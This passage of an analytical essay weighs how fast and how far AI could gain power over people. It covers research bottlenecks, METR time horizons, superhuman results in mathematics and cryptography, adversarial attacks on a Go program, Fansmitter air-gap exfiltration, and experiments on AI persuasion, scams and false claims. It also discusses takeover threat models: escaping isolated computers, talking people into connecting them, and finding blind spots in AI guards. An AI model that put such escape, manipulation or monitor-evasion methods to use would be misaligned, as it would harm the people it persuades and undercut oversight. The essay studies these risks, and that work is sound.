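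Kaj Sotala, one of Armstrong's co-authors, looked for an answer in research on human experts. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) describes two skills that experts have. An experienced firefighter usually recognises a fire as a familiar type and knows at once what to do. If the fire is unfamiliar, the firefighter imagines the result of each possible action. People acquire both skills through practice, but only in fields that are regular enough to learn from and give quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters work in such fields and become very good. Experience helps stockbrokers and intelligence analysts much less, because their fields mostly lack these conditions.

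An AI would also need regularities and feedback, but Sotala thinks it could still do much better than human experts, even in fields where the experts do badly. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of people who simply read newspapers. In a later forecasting contest, the best participants in his Good Judgement Project, called "superforecasters", beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. Their forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead. Most of them had no special knowledge of the subjects, so the experts had evidently not reached the limit of what anyone could predict.

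Sotala concludes that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, and that it remains plausible for an AI to become a dominant power within days or weeks. The superforecasters are decent evidence that there is room for improvement, but hardly any evidence that it could happen that fast. For the speed, Sotala relies mainly on the lack of any proven minimum time. His own account of expertise suggests a reason to doubt it, which is that some feedback arrives slowly. An AI can play a million games of chess overnight and learn from every result, but it has to wait until next year's elections to learn which of its predictions about them were right.

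### Waiting for experiments

A serial bottleneck is a step, such as a slow experiment, that faster thinking does not shorten. Suppose a project takes people 100 days, with 80 spent on thinking and 20 on experiments that last a day each. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster would finish the thinking in under 12 minutes. It would still need 20 days for the experiments, so the project would be only five times faster.

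In general, let b be the share of the time that nobody can shorten, and let s be the factor by which the rest speeds up. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (b + (1 − b)/s)

However large s becomes, the result never exceeds 1/b, which is five when b is 20%. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

Running experiments in parallel can loosen the bound. If none of the 20 experiments depends on the result of another, 20 laboratories could run them all in one day. The table compares the two cases with the original 100 days.

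| Speed of thinking | Experiments one after another | All experiments on the same day |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 100 days | 81 days (1.2 times faster) |
| 10 times human | 28 days (3.6 times faster) | 9 days (11 times faster) |
| 100 times human | 20.8 days (4.8 times faster) | 1.8 days (56 times faster) |
| 10,000 times human | 20 days (5 times faster) | 1 day (99 times faster) |

Often, though, the result of one experiment determines which one to do next. An AI could still save time by simultaneously running every experiment it might need. If each has two possible results, five successive experiments become 31, which a rich laboratory might afford, but 20 become more than a million. Extra laboratories also don't help when a single experiment is slow, as when doctors follow patients for five years to see whether a drug is safe. Parallel work therefore saves the most time when the delay comes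 from many short, independent tests and someone can pay for the equipment.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the AI follows the plan people would have followed. A better scientist might learn as much from six well-chosen experiments as from 20, or replace some experiments with simulations. The project would then take about six days, even if the experiments ran one at a time.

Amodei built his essay around the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much a little more intelligence would add to a particular kind of work. Economists ask the same question about labour, and an extra worker may add very little to a factory's output if every machine is already in use. Amodei writes that even when intelligence is plentiful, work can be held back by the pace of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and habits that protect people, and the laws of physics.

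Amodei thinks these obstacles would slow an AI a great deal at first, but that it would gradually find ways round many of them, though never round physics. He rejects both the view that a superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add little. In biology, he expects progress to become about ten times faster, even with AIs that think up to a hundred times faster than people.

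This approach is more useful than arguing over whether intelligence can do everything, because it allows for different answers in different fields. Amodei and Kelly both use particle physics as an example of a field short of data, but they would disagree about how many other fields are like it.

### AIs that improve AIs

AI research might be a field with unusually high returns, since better AIs could do more of it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that this would quickly make AIs vastly more intelligent than people. He criticises, among other things, a model of Bostrom's in which an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months, and then becomes infinite.

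Thorstad says that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect slower growth:

- Good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs approved in the United States, and in the 2000s to less than one.
- One bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of it can go faster and the rest can't, the gain is at most tenfold.
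- Better hardware needs mines, factories and energy, and chips are approaching physical limits.
- Exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

The comparison with chess depends on the choice of scale. On the usual rating scale, each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Since he wrote, the length of task that an AI can complete has emerged as one serious candidate.

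The argument that ideas get harder to find is stronger, and Thorstad notes that it holds however good the researchers are, because the difficulty comes from the problem. A growing supply of researchers can still make up for the growing difficulty for a while. Chip-makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip by spending far more on research, even though that research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

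Suppose, with invented figures, that the first doubling of AI capability takes 12 months and that each doubling also doubles the rate at which AIs can do research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much research as the last, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Runaway improvement therefore depends on whether AIs' research capacity grows faster than the amount of research each doubling requires, and nobody has measured either well.

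METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure the combined effect at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

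That is evidence against the view that AI could not yet help much with its own development. But it is hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Thorstad also allows for rapid progress early on, before researchers have used up the easy ideas. The two views differ about what comes next. Thorstad's case gets stronger if the speed-up stays near a factor of two as models improve, and much weaker if it rises to four and then eight.

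A smaller experiment shows how better models can speed up research. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, with help from either an older or a newer Claude model. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The task suited AI because a program's speed is easy to measure.

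### How long a task can an AI finish?

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's researchers measure length by timing skilled people on the tasks, which are mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to about 3.6 months.

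These times measure difficulty for people. The AI may finish much sooner, and it still fails half the tasks of that length.

The trend is more certain than the exact horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of more than two in either direction. Equal proportional increases in the horizon also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AIs than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This complicates using the measure against Thorstad, because the hours could rise exponentially without intelligence doing so.

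AIs do less well when a task calls for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, however, and METR rates the newest designs "borderline above the bar", while those of a year earlier fell clearly below it. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its AI capability index, some of its employees' real work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

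We would expect this pattern from Sotala's account of expertise. Companies improve their models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a computer can check the answers immediately. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

The gap also appears inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He used the 80% horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the same models, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Part of this gap may come from the 80% standard. If more than a fifth of real requests are unclear or impossible, no model can complete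 80% of them, however short they are. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to treat METR's horizons as a measure of ordinary work.

### The effect on productivity

The effect on the wider economy is even harder to see. Productivity has grown at a decent but unremarkable rate while AI has spread. Other factors also affect productivity, so we can infer little about AI's contribution from the overall growth rate.

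Amdahl's law helps explain how AI could transform some jobs without much visible effect on overall productivity. If AI made 5% of the economy's work twice as fast and did not change the rest, output per hour would rise by less than 3%. New technology also tends to raise productivity slowly. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around the motors.

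Unremarkable productivity growth is therefore poor evidence that AI lacks ability, but it counts against the idea that great ability alone changes the world quickly. Change is slow partly because companies choose to check an AI's work and keep certain decisions for people. If an AI were acting against its owners, those choices would slow it down only where it still needed their approval.

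## What do superhuman results in single fields show about general capability?

Speed and copying are reasons to expect great capability before anyone has seen it. Defenders of the risk argument also point to what AI has already done. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, note that chess programs are far better than any human, and think it natural to ask what will happen when AIs are that good at science, strategy and persuasion. Spelled out, the argument runs:

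1. AI has overtaken the best humans in one field after another.
2. Human ability was no ceiling in those fields, since AI went on improving after it passed the best humans.
3. The fields where humans still lead resemble the others in whatever made AI's success possible.
4. So people should expect an AI that beats the best humans in practically every field.

The premise about overtaking requires fair contests, which count the AI's failures as well as its successes and separate its work from that of its human partners. The premise about ceilings requires each field to have room for performance above the best human level, which noughts and crosses lacks. Writers seldom state the premise about resemblance, although the argument depends on it most, and a run of victories doesn't establish it. By 1900 machines had outdone people at lifting, digging and long-distance travel, but this wasn't evidence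 that a machine would soon write a good novel.

### Games, mathematics and ciphers

Go is the clearest case. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI company, built AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself and never studied a human game, so the level of human play could hardly have limited its skill. After three days it played the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol and won all 100 games. That score doesn't prove it was invincible, because a program that lost 3% of its games would have about a 5% chance of winning 100 in a row.

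Mathematics took longer. In 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

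A year later AI was solving problems that no one had been able to solve. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that OpenAI settled a fairly famous conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, settled the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids in September, and released 706 significant results at once in October. Navier–Stokes is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. Only one had been solved before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

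The next was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that would strictly limit how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. It says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had failed to prove this but had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, announced that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Hardly anyone had expected a proof so soon. According to Williams, expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that even one more Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of this one.

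Twelve days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The decades-old question is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a certain infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself. The answer is no, and an internal model found the counterexample, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras explained in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026).

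Test scores moved just as quickly. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, a result that QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

AI has also become good at breaking cryptography. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, so a key that took 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. The model needed 60 hours and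 about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

Results like these make it hard to deny that AI can solve mathematical problems that the best humans had failed to solve. How much of the work AI did alone varies. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival proof without AI, in a 900-page draft that other mathematicians are still working through. If it holds up, a human reached the same theorem at about the same time.

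Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and said that people had named it as such in advance. That would be a successful prediction only if they had also said what else an AI able to prove it could do. In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI asked to settle the hypothesis converts the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom uses the story to illustrate a goal without sensible limits, not to claim that a proof would need that much hardware. A mathematician and Claude, a language model, have since found a proof without hardware on that scale. Anyone who treated a proof as a sign of overwhelming power should now either say which other powers Claude has or admit that it was a poor sign.

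### One general system or many narrow ones?

AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. As long as each superhuman system worked in only one field, a critic could treat each victory as a separate piece of engineering that gave little evidence about what AI could do in other fields.

That objection is much weaker now, because general language models produced the results of 2026, and nobody had to invent a new kind of machine for each subject. The Claude models that worked on HAWK and the Riemann hypothesis belong to the same family that people use to write letters and computer programs. Other models in the family helped to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and OpenAI's GPT-6 models have designed new proteins.

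These results may still overstate how general any one model is. "Claude" and "GPT-6" each refer to several models, and the unreleased one that found a proof may differ from the one the public uses. Companies have also aimed their training at particular subjects, and Epoch AI names programming and mathematics as explicit targets. A model trained heavily on twenty subjects may excel at all of them and still be mediocre at another. The best evidence of general ability would be success at a task the company never trained the model for, but outsiders seldom know which tasks those are.

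### Why checkable tasks come first

A proof is a checkable task, and this helps an AI in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose its attempts at some theorem succeed once in a thousand tries. With a proof checker, it can make 3,000 attempts, throw away the failures, and have this chance of at least one correct proof:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Without a checker, somebody has to pick one of the 3,000 attempts by judgement, and a random pick still succeeds only once in a thousand times. Quick checking also helps in training.

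All the results described above have this advantage:

| Result | What people contributed | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 match (2017) | The rules of Go and the learning method | See who won |
| Attack on HAWK (July 2026) | One researcher worked with the model | Test the attack or recalculate its cost |
| 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (September 2026) | Mathematicians wrote the problems | Compare with known answers |
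| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | Alpöge guided the search | Run a proof checker |
| Invariant subspace problem (December 2026) | Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument | Run a proof checker |

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it within a day by running several checking programs. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, points out that this is a far stricter test than asking another language model whether the argument looks convincing. Explaining the proof to people is a different task, and no program can mark it. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians therefore know that the theorem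 is true, but not yet whether the proof contains the new ideas they had hoped for. The five-page paper on invariant subspaces suggests that AI proofs are not generally this hard to read.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also argue that many heads of AI companies ignore practical obstacles because they think of superintelligence as all-powerful. Their example is Amodei's forecast of a century's progress within a few years, which is an odd choice because the essay it comes from lists obstacles at length.

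Their evidence for the gap is better. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, which are clear rejections.

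According to their records, the agents proposed much the same ideas as the original authors, but tested them on small, artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction after that. They finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent, so they did not fail for lack of time or money. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the complaints that human reviewers made later, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Current AI could therefore identify many of the problems with the work but failed to fix them.

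Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and already had their own answers in mind. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways. Other studies of research agents, most of which used older models, had similar results. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that agents matched the published result on only a minority of tasks taken from *Nature* and its sister journals. Teams of agents did worse than their best member. This counts against the expectation that a million copies would work like a brilliant organisation. In another study the survey covers, reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but the advantage disappeared once experts had carried the ideas out.

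It is clearer that the gap exists than that it is growing. One trial in the summer of 2026 can't show a trend. Naam provides some evidence of growth. He finds that the length of task AI can reliably finish inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied, and was only about 12 minutes at the start of September. But impossible requests may be holding that figure down, in which case the gap would widen however good the models became. Open-ended ability may also be rising, but more slowly than other abilities.

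In a Substack note written after the experiment, Narayanan, one of the critics, accepted that AI might overcome these limits of creativity and judgement in the near future, and he stopped relying on them in his argument. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which is essential but too hard to specify for anyone to hand over. That is a claim about how organisations work, and better models alone would not refute it.

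Of the powers mentioned in takeover scenarios, the record of superhuman results best supports those whose results can be checked. Attempts to break into a computer mostly can be, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't, although failed attempts may alert the defenders. Improvements to the speed of an AI program can also be checked. A plan to keep fifty governments from uniting against an AI has no such check, and it can't be tried thousands of times. The record therefore supports Bostrom's hacking superpower far better than his strategic one.

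But human strategists also have no checker and mostly get one try. An AI would need better judgement than theirs to beat them, which may be a much lower standard than the perfect marks it gets in mathematics. The superforecasters Sotala describes showed that there can be plenty of room to improve on the usual experts. The gap in today's results is therefore a good reason to doubt that strategic superiority will arrive along with mathematical superiority, but it gives no reason to think that strategic ability stops at the human level.

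### A champion with a blind spot

Even in Go, the word "superhuman" needs qualifying. The Go program KataGo plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, yet human amateurs can beat the attacker.

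The attacking program wins by placing a small group of stones, letting KataGo surround them, and then surrounding KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. People can also learn the method. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, had used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

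Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences, including training the program against the trick. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

KataGo was superhuman against opponents who play the way Go players normally do, and its makers did not know it had a weakness that a person could exploit. This weakens the case for an AI that cannot lose. If such a weakness survived millions of practice games with fixed rules, AIs that act in the less orderly real world probably have weaknesses too, and a human opponent might find one.

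It would be rash to depend on that. The researchers found the trick by having a program play as many games as it needed against a copy of KataGo, which could not learn from its losses or avoid being tested. People can test an AI in a similar way in a laboratory before its release, but they could not do so freely with an AI that had escaped. An AI can also search for blind spots, including those in the AI systems that people use as guards.

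### Feats that look like magic

Defenders also use superhuman results in a second way, to make unproven powers seem less absurd. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this argument in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, a May 2025 essay also released on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). Some people imagine a superintelligence that escapes from a computer with no network connection, or builds nanomachines from simple components. Others reply that these things may be physically impossible. Alexander answers that a chimpanzee up a tree might also feel safe from humans, because it could never foresee arrows, ladders or helicopters.

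Alexander then tried a small experiment based on GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where a street-level photograph was taken. He gave o3, an OpenAI model of the time, five pictures that he thought contained almost nothing to go on. It named the correct region for a flat, empty plain near the border of Texas and New Mexico, and the nearest settlement for some rocks on a trail in Nepal. It did badly on a photograph of a student's bedroom, identifying it only as what looked like a dormitory room at a large American public university.

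*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low*, a forum post of June 2025, makes the same argument from human examples. Trevor Rainbolt, a well-known GeoGuessr player, has identified Indonesia from a picture of blue sky. The artist Stephen Wiltshire drew New York in detail after twenty minutes in a helicopter. Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran a drug empire from prison. The post uses these feats of ordinary human brains to raise the question of what a much better mind could do.

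Readers of the post disputed most of its examples. Rainbolt's video is a selection of his best guesses, and he attributes his skill to practice. Guzmán's brother ran the business while associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the prison staff, so that case is mainly about money. The other examples show that a person can become astonishingly good at one thing after years of work, and a chess program that beats everyone is no closer to running the world. One reader replied that an AI, unlike any human, could have many such skills at once. By then Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, was averaging 4,085 points on a GeoGuessr test. Another reader estimated Rainbolt's level on that test at 4,700 or more.

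Alexander's test is better evidence than a selection of successes, because he chose the photographs before he knew how the model would do and reported its failures. It supports the modest conclusion that people are poor judges of what a skilled observer can get out of a little information. The results are a fair reply to someone who calls a feat impossible only because they can't imagine how to do it.

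Superhuman results in single fields don't help us decide which impossible-looking feats are possible. A chimpanzee that expected humans to do everything it could not understand would have been right about helicopters, but wrong to expect humans to walk through cliffs. Very great skill also doesn't always look like magic. When AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess, it rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and experts can follow most of its moves.

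The AI could locate the Nepal photograph because soil, light and the shape of rocks depend on where a picture was taken. It failed with the bedroom because student rooms look alike across a continent. Greater intelligence can extract more from the evidence, but only what the evidence contains. So the question to ask about an unproven ability is what evidence a superintelligence would have to work with.

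People have done a version of something that sounds like magic, escaping from a computer with no network connection. In *Fansmitter*, Guri and colleagues (2016) used a program on an isolated computer to send out data by changing the speed of the cooling fans, while a phone in the same room picked up the sound. The method carried at most 900 bits an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte AI model would take about a million years to get out, while a 256-bit secret key would take 17 minutes.

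## How persuasive are AI systems, and how far could persuasion go?

An AI on an isolated computer would not need the fan if it could talk somebody into connecting the computer to a network. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might manage this, and persuasion plays a part in most takeover scenarios, because people control nearly everything an AI would need. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in October 2023 that he expected "superhuman persuasion" well before AI was superhuman at general intelligence. That phrase can mean at least four things:

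- shifting people's opinions further than a typical person can
- shifting opinions further than the best human persuaders can
- getting people to act against their own interests more often than skilled humans can
- getting anyone to do anything.

Persuasion would resemble omnipotence only if it could make anyone do anything. Takeover scenarios often require people to act against their interests, for example by helping an AI that will later harm them, and some seem to require an AI that can control people at will. Most persuasion experiments have measured opinions rather than actions.

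### Debaters, canvassers and chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of AI against skilled persuaders, with nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the table shows how much more each kind of persuader moved opinion than the control conversations did.

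| Persuader | Who took part | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best from a contest among 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 of the same debaters | 9.7 |
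| AI | Six models from four companies | About 12.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Apart from the canvassers, none of the 275 people who argued in these experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

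The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

So the AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. That is good evidence of an advantage in speed and knowledge, but it hardly suggests exceptional insight into what will persuade a particular person. Still, an AI with real opponents would have no reason to give up its speed advantage.

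When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

These results show that AI can shift opinions further than a typical person, and further than some very good persuaders, in text conversations between strangers. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than debaters, and so might a friend or family doctor. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) uses a much broader definition of persuasion that includes building relationships, holding attention and founding ideologies. Linch guesses that, by this definition, today's AIs are somewhere between the median person and the median professional.

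### More facts, fewer of them true

An earlier experiment helps explain where the persuasiveness comes from. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with almost 77,000 British adults about 707 political issues. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Instructions to appeal to people's moral values, or to draw out their experiences as some canvassers do, made models less persuasive than the plain instruction did.

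The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to choose each reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points.

Making AI more persuasive also made it somewhat less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, though, inaccuracy seemed to do little to reduce the AI's persuasiveness. False claims were associated with persuasion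 about as strongly as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

Many people worry most that an AI might use personal data to find each person's weak spot. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), a working paper by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, is the usual evidence for this. In their experiment, 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4, which sometimes had personal information about its opponent. With that information, GPT-4 had 81.7% higher odds than a human debater of increasing the opponent's agreement. Odds differ from probabilities, so if a human succeeded a third of the time (an invented figure), GPT-4 would succeed about 48% of the time.

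Without the personal information, GPT-4's lead over humans was small enough to be due to chance. This doesn't show that the information made the difference, because similar effects can easily produce one clear result and one unclear one. In the much larger 2025 experiment, personal information added less than half a point on average. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also reports mixed findings, and suggests asking which methods of personalisation work best instead of whether it works at all. The 2025 experiment gave models a person's stated opinion and about nine facts such as age and party. An AI that had read ten years of someone's messages would know much more, and we can't tell from these experiments how much that would help.

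### Acting against one's own interest

Critics have made a testable prediction about the harder kind of persuasion, which is getting people to act against their own self-interest. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at this, particularly teams of humans, and especially teams with simple automated tools. They argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning that part of the outcome is unpredictable however good the performer is, and they think trained people are already close to that limit.

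They insist on self-interest because many tests of persuasion ask people to give up nothing, or to give a small sum to charity, which people often do anyway. This requirement rules out the opinion experiments and a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or professional canvassers ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI raised far more than the canvassers, but few people would call donating part of a £1 bonus self-destructive.

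Two other experiments come closer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. A partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding, argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, so believing a false argument lost participants money. Participants got 70% of the questions right when they answered alone. When the partner was misleading them, they got 62% right with a human and 55% with Claude.

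*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) simulated part of a romance scam, in which criminals befriend a victim by text for weeks before proposing a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners they believed were human, though one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. About ten volunteers agreed when the AI asked, and four when the human did.

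| Experiment | Human rivals | Cost of agreeing | AI's result | Humans' result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Professional canvassers | Part of a £1 bonus | 21.3p above the control group | 6.6p above the control group |
| Liu and colleagues, misleading arguments | Online workers paid for success | Earnings from a quiz question | 46% chose the wrong answer | 35% chose the wrong answer |
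| Gressel and colleagues | Recruits with six hours' training | Almost none, since the app was harmless | 46% agreed | 18% agreed |

None of these results refutes the prediction. A refutation would need trained human rivals, real stakes for the person persuaded, and a large gap between the AI and those rivals, and every experiment lacks at least one. The scam simulation was also tiny, and the two partners recommended different apps. A larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. People were more willing to stake a small bonus after talking to the AI about investments than after reading printed arguments. But the AI did not significantly affect spending on health supplements or political donations, and the researchers did not compare it with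 human persuaders.

Even so, the evidence now leans against the prediction. The AI was more persuasive in all three comparisons, sometimes by a factor of two or three. Its win over the debaters also weakens the reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave, since it shows that highly trained people were not close to the limit of how much persuasion can change opinions. People may be much more careful when they have something to lose, but that would make persuasion hard for humans and AIs alike, and it wouldn't show that humans already persuade as well as possible.

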